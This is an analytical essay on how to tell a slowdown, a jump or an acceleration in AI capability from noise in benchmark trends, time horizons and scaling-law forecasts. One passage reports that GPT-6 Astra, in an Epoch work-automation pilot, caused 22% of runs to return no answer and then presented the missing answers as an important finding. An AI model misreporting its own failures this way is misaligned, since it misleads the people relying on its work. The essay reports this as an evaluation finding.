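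The formula fits a separate line to the new releases, and that line can start at any height. Someone who could assume that any change of pace began on a known date, without a jump, could detect it sooner by measuring how far new models fall below the old line. If progress stopped completely, the best model three months later would already be 3.5 points below the line, more than twice the usual scatter. But this method can't distinguish a change of pace from one weak model. GPT-5 Pro was about 2 points below the line in October 2025, even though progress hadn't stopped.

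### Why it usually takes longer

Those counts are close to the best case, for several reasons.

The old trend is itself uncertain. In December 2025, Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* put it at 15.5 points a year since the start of 2024, with a 90% range from 13 to 18, or a standard error of about 1.5. Because of this uncertainty, a drop of 3 points a year in the trend would never reach two standard errors, however many models followed. A halving of the trend would still be detectable after four models.

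The scatter in the table is estimated from older models, which is reasonable if new scores are about as noisy as old ones. An observer who estimated the scatter from the new releases alone would need a gap of almost 13 standard errors to detect a change with three releases, and more than 4 with four.

Nobody knows in advance when a change will begin. An observer who tries every possible date and keeps the most striking one is more likely to mistake chance variation for a change. In long series, the usual correction for this raises the detection threshold from two standard errors to about three. A halving then takes five quarterly releases to detect, and a fall to 11 takes eight, which cover 21 months. Even with years of data, the date can remain uncertain. In one analysis, Epoch AI dated the last speedup to April 2024 on its own index and to October 2024 on METR's time horizon. Ho and colleagues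 also point out that their method is designed to find a single sharp break, while real changes may be more gradual.

The formula also assumes that the models' errors are independent, and often they aren't. A Pro version is largely the same model allowed to run longer, so the four records of 2025 were two pairs of closely related models. If both members of a pair do unusually well or badly for the same reason, they count as little more than one release. Anthropic sells one model under two names (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so counting both would add no information.

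Finally, people tend to look for a change just after a model has disappointed or amazed them. Suppose an observer runs a new test every quarter for two years, each with a one-in-20 chance of a false alarm. If the eight tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 34%, though the real figure is lower because successive tests share data. The slow stretch of 2025 is an example, since it stands out only as the slowest of ten runs. Even considered alone, it is just 1.5 standard errors below the trend, because its four models came out within six months.

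### More time helps more than more models

Doubling the time between releases halves the standard error. Doubling the number of releases in the same period cuts it by 30% at most.

| Releases | Spacing | Time covered | Standard error (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Monthly | 5 months | 4.3 |
| 3 | Half-yearly | 1 year | 2.1 |
| 5 | Quarterly | 1 year | 1.9 |
| 13 | Monthly | 1 year | 1.3 |
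| 5 | Half-yearly | 2 years | 0.9 |

Three models spread over a year estimate the slope twice as precisely as six models released over five months, because the slope depends mostly on the earliest and latest models. If three releases are evenly spaced, the middle one has no effect on the slope. Models released within the same few months are also the most likely to share errors, so the 13 monthly releases would probably give a less precise estimate than the table suggests.

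A few launches in quick succession are weak evidence about whether progress has slowed. If the pace of progress halved tomorrow and one new model came out each month, the slowdown measured from the first six models would still be less than two standard errors.

### Which models get counted?

Before fitting anything, an observer has to choose which releases to include, and each choice introduces its own bias.

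#### Records can't fall

Many charts include only models that beat every earlier one, so the series can never go down. If ability stopped rising, no new points would appear, and there would be nothing to put into the formula. The only sign of a wall would be that the time since the last record kept growing.

The 13 record holders came 53 days apart on average. If records arrived at random at that rate, the chance of waiting at least t days for the next one would be e^(−t/53). Claude Fable 5 had held the record for twelve weeks by September 1, 2026, and the chance of a wait at least that long would be about 20%. The chance would fall below 5% only after more than five months. The actual waits were more regular than random ones, so a somewhat shorter wait would already be a warning. GPT-4 led for almost a year, far longer than either limit, before another model overtook it.

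A chart of records also leaves out near misses. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 both came within a point and a half of Fable 5. That could mean rivals were catching up or everyone was nearing the same ceiling, but the chart shows no sign of either.

Luck has the opposite effect. Suppose two models are equally capable and each score has an error of about 1.5 points. The higher score will exceed their true level by about 0.8 points on average, and with ten such models the excess grows to 2.3 points. Having more models can therefore raise the record by a point and a half without any progress. Epoch AI's study of acceleration connected the records with straight lines, which removes the effect of more frequent releases but not that of luck.

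#### Small steps and version numbers

If scores rise 14 points a year, a company that releases a model every six months gains an average of 7 points per release. With monthly releases, the average gain would be only 1.2 points, less than the scatter, and almost three in ten models would score lower than the one before.

For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 149.6 in November 2025, slightly less than GPT-5 had scored three months earlier. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol followed by July 2026, with GPT-5.6 Sol scoring 161.1. No release gained more than 4 points over the previous one, but together they added 11 points in the eleven months after GPT-5, close to the usual pace. Someone who compared each release only with the previous one could have been disappointed most of the time.

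Companies choose version numbers for marketing, so equal steps in version number don't mark equal gains in score or equal increases in compute. Claude Opus gained 5.0 points from version 4.5 to 4.6, 1.0 from 4.6 to 4.7 and 1.8 from 4.7 to 4.8. GPT-5 apparently had a smaller pretraining run than its predecessor, despite its higher version number. A chart that plots scores against version numbers therefore can't show how much a given amount of extra compute improves a model.

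#### Models that stay inside the company

Companies also decide whether and when the public sees a model. Anthropic staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model's limited release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports that on April 16 the company released Opus 4.7 to everyone and admitted it was weaker than Mythos.

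According to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7*, the model ranked third on the public index at its release. It scored one point higher than Opus 4.6, released ten weeks earlier, a pace of 5 points a year. A customer who knew only the generally available Claude models could reasonably have suspected a plateau, but Anthropic already had a much stronger model in use.

Companies still keep some models internal. In September 2026, Anthropic mentioned two more that it had no plans to release. Outsiders can't include such models in their charts, so a flat public record is stronger evidence about what companies are selling than about what they can build.

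### A jump or a faster pace?

Claims that progress has sped up face the same difficulties, and Mythos Preview is the clearest case. In the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic tested whether its own progress had accelerated, using its version of the Epoch index, which draws on hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. It included only Claude models that had set a new company record. It fitted one line to the scores before a chosen break date and another to the scores after it, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. With the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3.

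The essay *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the slopes behind those ratios. With the break at Opus 4.5 (November 2025), the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break at Opus 4.6 (February 2026), it rises from 15.7 to 67.4. Mythos Preview followed Opus 4.6 by two months, and two months at 4.28 times the old pace equal 8.6 months of progress at the old pace, which gives the essay its title. Scores read off Anthropic's chart show a smaller gain of about 8 points, which used to take about six months.

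A one-time jump explains why the ratio depends so much on the break date, because the same jump produces a steeper slope when it is spread over less time. Anthropic later put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the line through its earlier models. If the underlying pace had stayed at 15 points a year, those extra points would look like a doubling of the pace when spread over the four and a half months since Opus 4.5, and like more than a tripling when spread over the two months since Opus 4.6.

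The jump itself was probably real, since 5.8 points is almost four times the scatter of 1.5 used above. The evidence is weaker than this comparison suggests, because few of Anthropic's benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview well, and a different selection could have changed its score. Anthropic sensibly checked whether the ratio held up when it removed groups of benchmarks and models. It also recalculated the index as of each past release to see whether every new model had looked like a break at the time.

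But if the break is placed at Opus 4.6, only one model comes after it, which is too few to establish a pace. A jump followed by a return to 15 points a year fits the data perfectly, and so does a permanent fourfold speedup. Anthropic said it did not know whether the faster trend would continue. Todd argued at the time that a single model should barely change anyone's estimate of the trend, which is correct if the estimate comes from one straight line through all the data. If eight earlier records were spread evenly over about two years, adding a ninth that lay 5.8 points above the trend line would raise the slope by only about 1.5 points a year.

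*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* illustrates what would happen if the faster pace continued. It converts the jump into a time horizon of 87 hours and doubles it every month, which gives more than 11,000 hours, or over five years of full-time work, by the end of 2026. The essay doesn't treat this as likely and describes Mythos Preview as probably an outlier. METR's November results justified that caution, putting the best models' time horizon at about one work week.

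#### What the next models showed

Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the Mythos announcement and scored about one point above Anthropic's old trend line, within the usual scatter. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, took this as evidence that Mythos Preview was above the trend because it was larger. Todd guessed that Mythos might be five times the size of Opus because its price was about five times as high, and noted that Anthropic couldn't repeat such an increase with every model. If they are right, the jump suggests that making a model larger still worked. Anthropic credits human research for the gains it could identify, but keeps the details secret.

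Opus 4.7 was a weak test of whether the pace had changed. If it was a smaller model than Mythos Preview, it should have scored lower either way. There had also been little time to use Mythos Preview in developing it. In May, Opus 4.8 also fell on the old trend line, so the Opus models had kept their old pace for two releases in a row.

Neither model affected Anthropic's slope ratio. Anthropic explained in July that it calculates the ratio only from record-setting models; it plots the others on the chart but leaves them out of the fit. This biases the ratio upward after any jump, because the model that jumps raises it immediately and weaker models that follow can't lower it. The ratio falls only when a later model beats the record by a modest amount.

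The models of the summer were a better test. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company scored three of its strongest models on the same version of the scale:

| Model | Released | Score on Anthropic's index | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 159.5 | 156.3–165.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 160.7 | 157.4–167.1 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 162.0 | 158.2–169.0 |

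A line through these scores rises by 11 points a year. The formula gives that slope a standard error of about 9 points a year, which is large because the three models cover only twelve weeks. The slope is still about six standard errors below the 67 points a year implied by the most extreme interpretation of Mythos Preview, so that interpretation was wrong. A doubled pace would be 28.8 points a year. The slope is just under two standard errors below that, so these three models don't quite rule it out.

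Using the same version of the scale matters here. Anthropic scored Opus 5 at 162.1 in July, but refitting the index lowered that to 160.7. Comparing the July score for Opus 5 with the September score for Mythos 5.1 would have shown no progress.

Anthropic became more confident as these results came in. In July it doubted that the slope had changed again, but it called the picture inconclusive because Opus 5 was the first Opus model above the old line. In September it judged that Mythos Preview had been "a one-time event that shifted the entire trend line upward". New models had stayed above the old line by a similar margin, as expected after a single jump followed by a return to the old pace.

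This same jump may account for part of the 1.9-fold acceleration that METR later found in Anthropic's scores since October 2025. A one-time gain of 5.8 points in the middle of a twelve-month period adds about 8.7 points a year to the slope of a line fitted through that period. Anthropic's earlier slope was 13.6 points a year, so the jump alone would raise it to 22.3, about 1.6 times as steep, even with no lasting change of pace.

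#### The same question again in November

Todd had proposed a simple test in the spring, which was to see whether the next one or two big releases would also be above the trend on Epoch's public index. GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5 were both above it, but not by an unusual amount. The next two record holders, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2, were further above it, with Fable 5.2 about 6 points above.

From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, the record rose from 162.5 to 174 in five months, a pace of 27 points a year. The standard error of a pace measured from two models that far apart is about 5 points a year, so this pace is 2.6 standard errors above the trend. That would be significant under the ordinary test, but not under the stricter test for a break whose date nobody had specified in advance.

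The estimate is also sensitive to small revisions. Epoch AI now lists Opus 4.7 at 157, about a point higher than in its September data, and gives the best score on the index as 173. If Fable 5's score has also risen by a point, the pace drops to about 23 points a year and the gap shrinks to 1.7 standard errors.

The autumn models could therefore be another jump or the start of a faster pace. If Fable 5.2 counts as the first of three quarterly releases, the third will arrive in about May 2027. By then the new slope alone should distinguish a doubled pace from a return to 14 points a year, though a smaller speedup would take longer to confirm.

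## Can the limits of a test be mistaken for the limits of AI?

More releases help only if the test can still measure differences between them. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9% on the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3, and 100% on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench. The next model can't gain more than two points on any of these tests, so charts of their scores will flatten whether or not AI keeps improving.

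People can also make the opposite mistake and miss a real wall. Scores sometimes rise while the skill people care about stays the same, for example because developers trained for the test or let the model spend longer on each answer.

### How steady gains become a flat score

The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index shows how a benchmark runs out of room to measure progress. For example, a benchmark might have a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.08, and each model in a series might have 10 more points of ability than the last. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, a new model would arrive every eight or nine months.

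| Ability | Score | Gain in percentage points | Questions failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 | 40.1% | | 59.9% |
| 145 | 59.9% | 20 | 40.1% |
| 155 | 76.9% | 17 | 23.1% |
| 165 | 88.1% | 11 | 11.9% |
| 175 | 94.3% | 6 | 5.7% |
| 185 | 97.3% | 3 | 2.7% |
| 195 | 98.8% | 1 | 1.2% |
| 205 | 99.5% | Less than 1 | 0.5% |

Ability rises by the same amount at every step, but the gains in score shrink from 20 points to almost nothing. If the benchmark has 100 questions, luck alone typically moves a score near 97% by about 1.6 points, more than either of the last two gains.

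When scores are near the maximum, the failure rate is more informative than the score. In the last rows of the table, the failure rate more than halves each time, so plotting it on a logarithmic axis would still show steady progress. But this works only if the failures are the models' own errors.

Benchmarks often contain errors. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that Epoch AI's corrections raised scores across the board and left the ranking of models much the same. Models hadn't been losing anything like 42% of the marks, because not every error causes a right answer to be marked wrong. Still, if a tenth of a test's official answers are wrong, a perfect model will score about 90%, and every strong model will level off there. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported that Epoch had reviewed eight other benchmarks. It verified one, found three flawed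 and could not judge the other four.

### The end of METR's task suite

METR's time horizon has no maximum score, but METR can run out of long tasks. Its suite in early 2026 had about 230 tasks, and none took a person more than 30 hours. METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, with a 95% range of 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that this was at the upper end of what the suite could measure.

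METR's formula helps explain why the range is so wide. With the β of 0.86 used earlier, a model with a horizon of 8.5 hours should succeed on 37% of 16-hour tasks, and one with a horizon of 55 hours on 74%. By Cotra's count, the suite had only 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours. On 19 tasks, a model that succeeds half the time could easily score anywhere from 27% to 73% by luck. METR therefore couldn't distinguish a horizon of one long working day from one of more than a working week.

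If METR had kept using this suite, it might have had to report "at least 16 hours" for successive models. On a chart, those identical lower bounds would have looked like a plateau.

#### How much depends on the analysis

The problem began before Mythos Preview. In a note METR published on the limits of the measure, one of the original paper's main authors said they had "no idea" whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. They also thought it made little sense to care whether a new model was 10% or 20% above the previous best.

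In March 2026, METR tested how much its estimates depended on choices in the analysis. Those choices affected the estimates for the strongest models most, because these models were closest to the upper limit of the test suite.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on recent models' 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Fit other reasonable curves to success against task length | Down by up to 35% |
| Correct for errors in the human times | Down by perhaps 30%, but anywhere from 0% to 60% |
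| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | Down by 10% to 15% |
| Leave out tasks that anyone can look up | Down by 40% for Claude Opus 4.6, little change for most others |

All of these changes lower the estimates for the best models, so METR's earlier estimates were probably a little too high. Noise in the human times contributes to this because the tasks that appear longest are likely to be ones whose length someone overestimated.

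A model's 50% horizon can fall even when its results only improve. When METR edited Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. This happened because METR fits each model with a curve that has a single slope. Occasional failures on trivial tasks make the curve slope gently, so it can reach 50% at longer task lengths. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper.

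These corrections affect the exact position of one model much more than they affect the trend. Even a 40% cut is only about three-quarters of a doubling.

#### A longer suite

METR has since extended the suite again. According to Newsroom America, Kinniment and colleagues' November 2026 update added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended work. The work-week horizon that Faisal reports for GPT-6 Astra was measured on this suite, so the apparent limit near 16 hours was a limit of the old tasks.

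METR can't add longer tasks indefinitely, though. Almost everyone who works on a project for months works with other people, while the tasks in the original suites were self-contained. METR points out that it had no tasks in which a model exchanges messages with a person. So it is unclear whether a model with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or only someone who works alone.

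High reliability is also hard to measure. To estimate the length of tasks that a model completes successfully 99% of the time, METR would need about 300 very different tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

Harder tests can make progress visible again. In July 2026, Bogaart and colleagues described MirrorCode, a test that Epoch AI developed with METR. Models work for up to several weeks to rebuild existing programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. The best model scored 56%, near the middle of the scale, where a gain in ability adds the most points.

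### When scores rise faster than ability

A developer can train for a test without seeing its questions. METR notes that any task a program can grade can also serve as a reinforcement learning exercise. A company that trains its models on many such exercises may raise their time horizons without improving them as much at work that is harder to grade. The original suite was especially vulnerable to this because it had only 14 tasks that would take people between one and four hours, the range of the best models' horizons for most of 2025. Success on one or two more of those tasks could noticeably raise a model's horizon.

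Leaked questions are easier to check for. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, along with their solutions. METR recalculated models' time horizons without those tasks, and for most models the 50% horizon changed by only 5% to 10%, sometimes upward. If models had memorized the public solutions, removing those tasks should have consistently lowered their horizons.

The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from RE-Bench, a group of five public AI research problems. On one, Opus 4.5 had failed every attempt and Opus 4.6 passed every attempt. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR's analyst believed the scores were legitimate, because Opus 4.6 is unusually good at this kind of optimization problem in general.

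That explanation is plausible, though outsiders can't confirm it. But even if the whole difference came from leaked answers, the inflation would be worth about three months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. Leaks of that size could mislead someone comparing two models, but they couldn't have produced a trend that has lasted for years. Training aimed at similar tasks is a more serious possibility, because leaving out the public tasks doesn't detect it.

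#### Longer answers and easier conditions

A company can also raise a model's score without further training by using more inference compute on each answer, as OpenAI's charts for o1 showed. The gain is real, because the model does solve more problems. But anyone who compares a new model at its highest setting with an old one at a low setting will overestimate how much training has improved.

Scores also depend on how the test is run. MindStudio, a software company, objects to how OpenAI presented Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI ran Astra with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next, but compared the result with scores that older models had earned under less favorable conditions. MindStudio grants that the adapter may fairly reflect how people use the product. Someone would have to test the older models with the adapter to know how much of the gain came from it.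 The ARC Prize team, which runs the benchmark, called the result a real step change in interactive reasoning but cautioned that it did not prove general intelligence.

Other gains are harder to explain this way. In simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, OpenAI found that Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Astra didn't get its higher score by taking longer, though time is an imperfect measure of compute because a model can also finish sooner on faster chips.

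### Learning from experience

Some abilities may lag badly while average scores rise. Epoch AI's EBR-bench, launched in July 2026, tests whether models learn from their own attempts by having them repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game. Bogaart and colleagues reported little evidence that the models improved with practice.

Models can still get better at strategy games. Mantell and Stewart reported in October that within six months the best models had gone from struggling to beat the video game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. The games are different, so the comparison is loose. But developers can make each new model a better player even if no model improves much through its own practice. A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so any lessons it draws from earlier games have to fit into the text it carries forward.

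EBR-bench supports Sutskever's view that today's methods lack something important. It is much weaker evidence for a wall, because a poor result at one date doesn't show that the ability has stopped improving or that more compute couldn't help. The July results also predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

### Consistency and vision

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) looked for simple questions that good models still get wrong. One shows several coffee mugs and asks how many in front have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions, in 136 families of four closely related versions.

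The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and related versions, they averaged 85.8%. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, names GPT-6.2 Astra as the leader, with 92.4%.

The lower average is mostly a result of simple arithmetic rather than a separate weakness. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The stricter scoring is still useful because it spreads the five best models over 12 points, while their single-try scores are within two points of each other. It also matters to anyone who wants to leave a model unsupervised.

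Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries. The exam therefore can't measure how often models fail at simple questions in general. It also doesn't show that reliability has stopped improving. The gap between a model's best and most consistent performance ranged from 80 points to less than 8 across the 18 models, though some of the models were small, cheap ones rather than older versions of the leading models.

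The vision results are more troubling, because errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers and extra reasoning helped far less there than on text. More inference compute, one of the main ways developers have kept overall progress going, may therefore do little for a model that misreads the picture.

Two other tests point to the same weakness. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 9 of 85 visual tasks and Claude Fable 5, which then held the record on Epoch's general index, solved 3. Three people averaged 96%. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified the causes of 8,573 failed attempts at visual reasoning. Errors in perception accounted for 53% and errors in abstract reasoning for 5%. Most of the rest were failures to infer something the image didn't directly show. When at least five models failed the same task, typically 80% of them failed for the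 same reason, so the cause is probably something today's models have in common.

Vision is therefore the best candidate here for a limit that higher average scores conceal. But most of the evidence shows how poor models' vision is, and little of it shows how fast that is changing. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, a gap of five to seven doublings, or three to four years at one doubling every seven months. Astra's improvement on OSWorld suggests that models are still getting better at using computers, despite the remaining problems with their vision.

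### Similar scores, different work

Epoch AI also tested models on its own work, with tasks ranging from designing graphics to planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded the models' output against the standards Epoch applies to its employees. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

The requirements they missed may have been the hardest, so they weren't necessarily 65% of the way to replacing an employee. Every one of those tasks would still have needed revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was studying.

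In November Hong tested the next pair, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. They were roughly level on the Epoch index, but Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks and Fable scored 17 points higher. If the tasks and grading were much the same as in October, OpenAI's best model had gained about five points on the index but none on the work tasks, while Anthropic's had gained about eight points on the index and 17 on the work tasks.

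The 17-point gap in the October round is a good reason not to treat equal index scores as equal usefulness. The index combines different skills, and Lee had already found that the first GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering. But the gap is not good evidence of a general stall. The round had only 11 tasks, so large differences on two or three could produce a gap of that size, and GPT-6.2 Astra came first on the professional tasks that Kan and colleagues used.

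No model met Epoch's employee standard on any task in the November test, partly because of how Epoch chose the tasks. Hong, Burnham and Bye had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers remove each task once a model can do it, they will keep finding that models fail every remaining task. METR has a similar bias, because it mostly designs tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two.

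Models also showed weak judgment in METR's November update. Newsroom America reports that models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. If METR gives only a pass or a fail, models could improve a great deal before their scores rise at all, because a logistic curve is as flat near 0% as it is near 100%.

The Remote Labor Index shows how such a score can start to rise. It measures how often AI can complete real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, well enough for a paying client to accept. The best system scored 2.5% when the test came out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, about twice the 8.3% of Claude Opus 4.8. A client would still reject about five projects in six. But on a logistic curve, going from 2.5% to 15.8%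 takes as large a gain in ability as going from 50% to 88%. Some of that gain came from better software around the models, which helps them use tools and organize their work.

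## Which evidence would tell a wall from a slower trend?

Even with perfect benchmarks, scores could flatten because developers had reached a limit, run short of chips or kept their best models private. The best evidence for telling these causes apart comes from experiments in which a developer changes only the amount of compute.

### Forecasts made before the run

In a controlled scaling run, a team trains a series of small models with the same data, design and rules for choosing settings. The team fits a formula to their losses and records the loss it predicts for a much larger model before training that model, so nobody can adjust the forecast afterwards. A loss well above the forecast suggests that returns to compute have fallen, while a match means that they held up, at least to that size. Only the scale changes between these models, whereas commercial releases differ in dozens of ways.

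Marin, a project that trains language models in the open, did this with a series of models called Delphi, whose training budgets run from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 operations. According to *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, Marin's description of one of the smaller models, the team predicted the largest model's loss to within 0.2%, using 300 times less compute than training that model took. In May 2026 the team tried again with a model of a different design. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, gives the predicted loss as 2.252, and the finished model's loss was slightly lower. *ArchSpace* (2026) reports a similar test, in which formulas fixed beforehand predicted the losses of larger runs to within 0.5%.

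How well this works depends on the forecasting method. *Meta Models* (2026) reanalyzed the first Marin series and found that the team's forecasts for its seven larger runs missed by 0.018 on average. The standard formula, fitted to the same small runs, missed by 0.149, which is nearly as much as the 0.176 fall that the corrected formula predicts between a model with 10 billion parameters and one with 100 billion. Someone using the standard formula could have mistaken its error for a wall or a breakthrough, depending on the direction of the error.

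Poor tuning can also make scaling appear to hit a wall when it hasn't. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) varied how many combinations of training settings they tried for each model size. They could see no scaling law with 4 combinations, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Careless tuning hurts the results of small models most. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. If a team tunes carelessly, its small models do worse than they should, so the fitted line is too steep and a normal large model seems to fall short of the trend.

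#### What stays private

None of the published forecasts found a wall, but the runs were small. Marin's largest used one five-thousandth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. The AI company Magic has charted its own models up to ten times Marin's largest compute. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* gives errors of 0.890, 0.770, 0.647 and 0.587 on mathematical reasoning at 10^21, 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 operations. The last tenfold increase reduced the error by only about half as much as the one before, which looks like a bend, but a power law with a floor comes within about 2% of all four values. If all four are finished runs, chance may have lowered the third error or raised the fourth, and only a forecast made before the fourth run could settle whether the bend is real.

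Large developers have better evidence. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes how the company tests proposed changes on a "ladder" of models, with 365 million to 36 billion parameters in use per token. The company fits a scaling law to the old design and calculates how much compute that design would need to match the new one. A result of 1.3 means the old design would need 30% more compute. The company warns that such gains often shrink as compute grows, so an improvement measured on small models may be worth much less at the frontier.

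Other frontier labs probably keep similar records, since a company is unlikely to commit to an enormous run without a forecast. Outsiders rarely see enough to repeat the test. Microsoft AI withholds its full list of datasets for privacy, legal, safety and competitive reasons, and OpenAI published its losses by date but left out the compute.

### Bends that earlier points don't reveal

A forecast that was right up to one size can fail at the next. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula for curves whose slope changes. With one break it is

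y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here y is the error and x is the compute or other quantity being scaled. The floor is a, and b sets the height of the curve. The constant c₀ is the steepness before the break, c₁ is the change in steepness, d is the point where the break occurs, and f sets how gradual the break is. If c₁ equals −c₀, the curve goes flat after the break, which is a hard wall.

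The table shows how far such a curve lies above one that never breaks. It covers only the loss above the floor and uses c₀ = 0.18, the approximate value from the corrected scaling formula.

| Compute, relative to the break | Excess with a sharp break (f = 0.1) | Excess with a gradual break (f = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| Half | 0.002% | 7.6% |
| Equal | 1.3% | 13% |
| Twice | 13% | 22% |
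| Ten times | 51% | 54% |

A gradual break gives some warning, because the largest runs drift further and further above the line. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) recommends checking the errors for this trend before committing a larger budget. A sharp break gives almost no warning, because even at half the compute where the wall begins, the excess above the line is far too small to measure.

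Caballero and colleagues ran into this problem with a small model learning to add four-digit numbers. Its performance began to improve much faster at around 415 training examples. They could forecast the rest of the curve only when they included runs with at least 720 examples. Even with noiseless simulated data, they needed points from about 415 upwards. They conclude that no existing method can extrapolate past a later break in the curve if it is sharp enough and far enough away.

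Marin's success over a factor of 300 therefore doesn't guarantee success over the next factor of 300. But being unable to rule out a break is not evidence that one is coming, and the break in the addition task was an improvement. With enough breaks, the formula can also fit almost any smooth curve, as its inventors acknowledge.

A wall at the frontier would also be hard to see at first because most of the loss is an irreducible floor. The corrected formula predicts a loss of 1.878 for a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, of which only 0.061 is above the floor. If a hard wall began there, a run with twice the compute would have a loss 0.4% above its forecast, which is within the margin in *ArchSpace*. A run with ten times the compute would have a loss 1.1% above its forecast, which a careful team should notice. These figures extrapolate the formula far beyond its data, but they suggest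 that a convincing test needs several times the compute at which the wall is suspected to begin.

### Flat scores in a controlled run

Scores on individual tasks are a much less reliable guide than loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 (39%). On the others, performance fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed only noise or no trend.

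The trends also depended on the experimental setup. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second study, and three of them showed clearly different trends there. For one of the three, a test of yes-or-no questions called BoolQ, the trend seemed to be missing only because the second study's models were too similar in loss. Lourie and colleagues add that better methods may make such results more predictable. Until then, a flat trend on one task gives very little evidence about scaling, even when the team has controlled everything else.

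Marin's approach avoids part of the problem. Its models trained with less than about 10^21 operations score close to chance, but the probability they give to correct answers rises smoothly as training compute grows. Marin forecasts that probability first, then converts it into a score using a curve fitted to other developers' models. If scores are flat but the probabilities keep rising, the models are still improving.

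### Correcting for inputs

People outside the labs can't run controlled tests at the frontier, but they can estimate how fast inputs are growing and whether progress per unit of input has changed. The usual measure of input is effective compute, which is actual compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms and data.

Suppose, for illustration, that a capability index rises 13 points for every tenfold increase in effective compute. If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold. The base-10 logarithm of 12 is 1.08, so the index gains 13 × 1.08, or about 14 points a year.

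| Illustrative case | Compute growth | Efficiency growth | Points per tenfold increase | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4× | 3× | 13 | 14 |
| Compute slows | 2× | 3× | 13 | 10 |
| Compute and efficiency both slow | 2× | 1.7× | 13 | 7 |
| Returns fall | 4× | 3× | 9.4 | 10 |
| Hard wall | 4× | 3× | 0 | 0 |

Progress falls from 14 points a year to 10 whether compute grows more slowly or each increase in compute yields a smaller gain. Only figures on the inputs can show which has happened.

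The efficiency figure is very uncertain. Whitfill and colleagues estimate from METR's time horizons that algorithms improved about 3.5-fold a year, but their 95% interval runs from roughly 2-fold to 37-fold. With compute growing fourfold and the index rising 14 points a year, the low end implies returns of about 16 points per tenfold increase in effective compute, and the high end about 6. Researchers also usually infer efficiency from how much less compute a newer model needs for the same score, so they can easily mistake a fall in returns for a fall in algorithmic progress. This correction can explain a large slowdown, but it can't detect a small change in returns.

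#### Published forecasts

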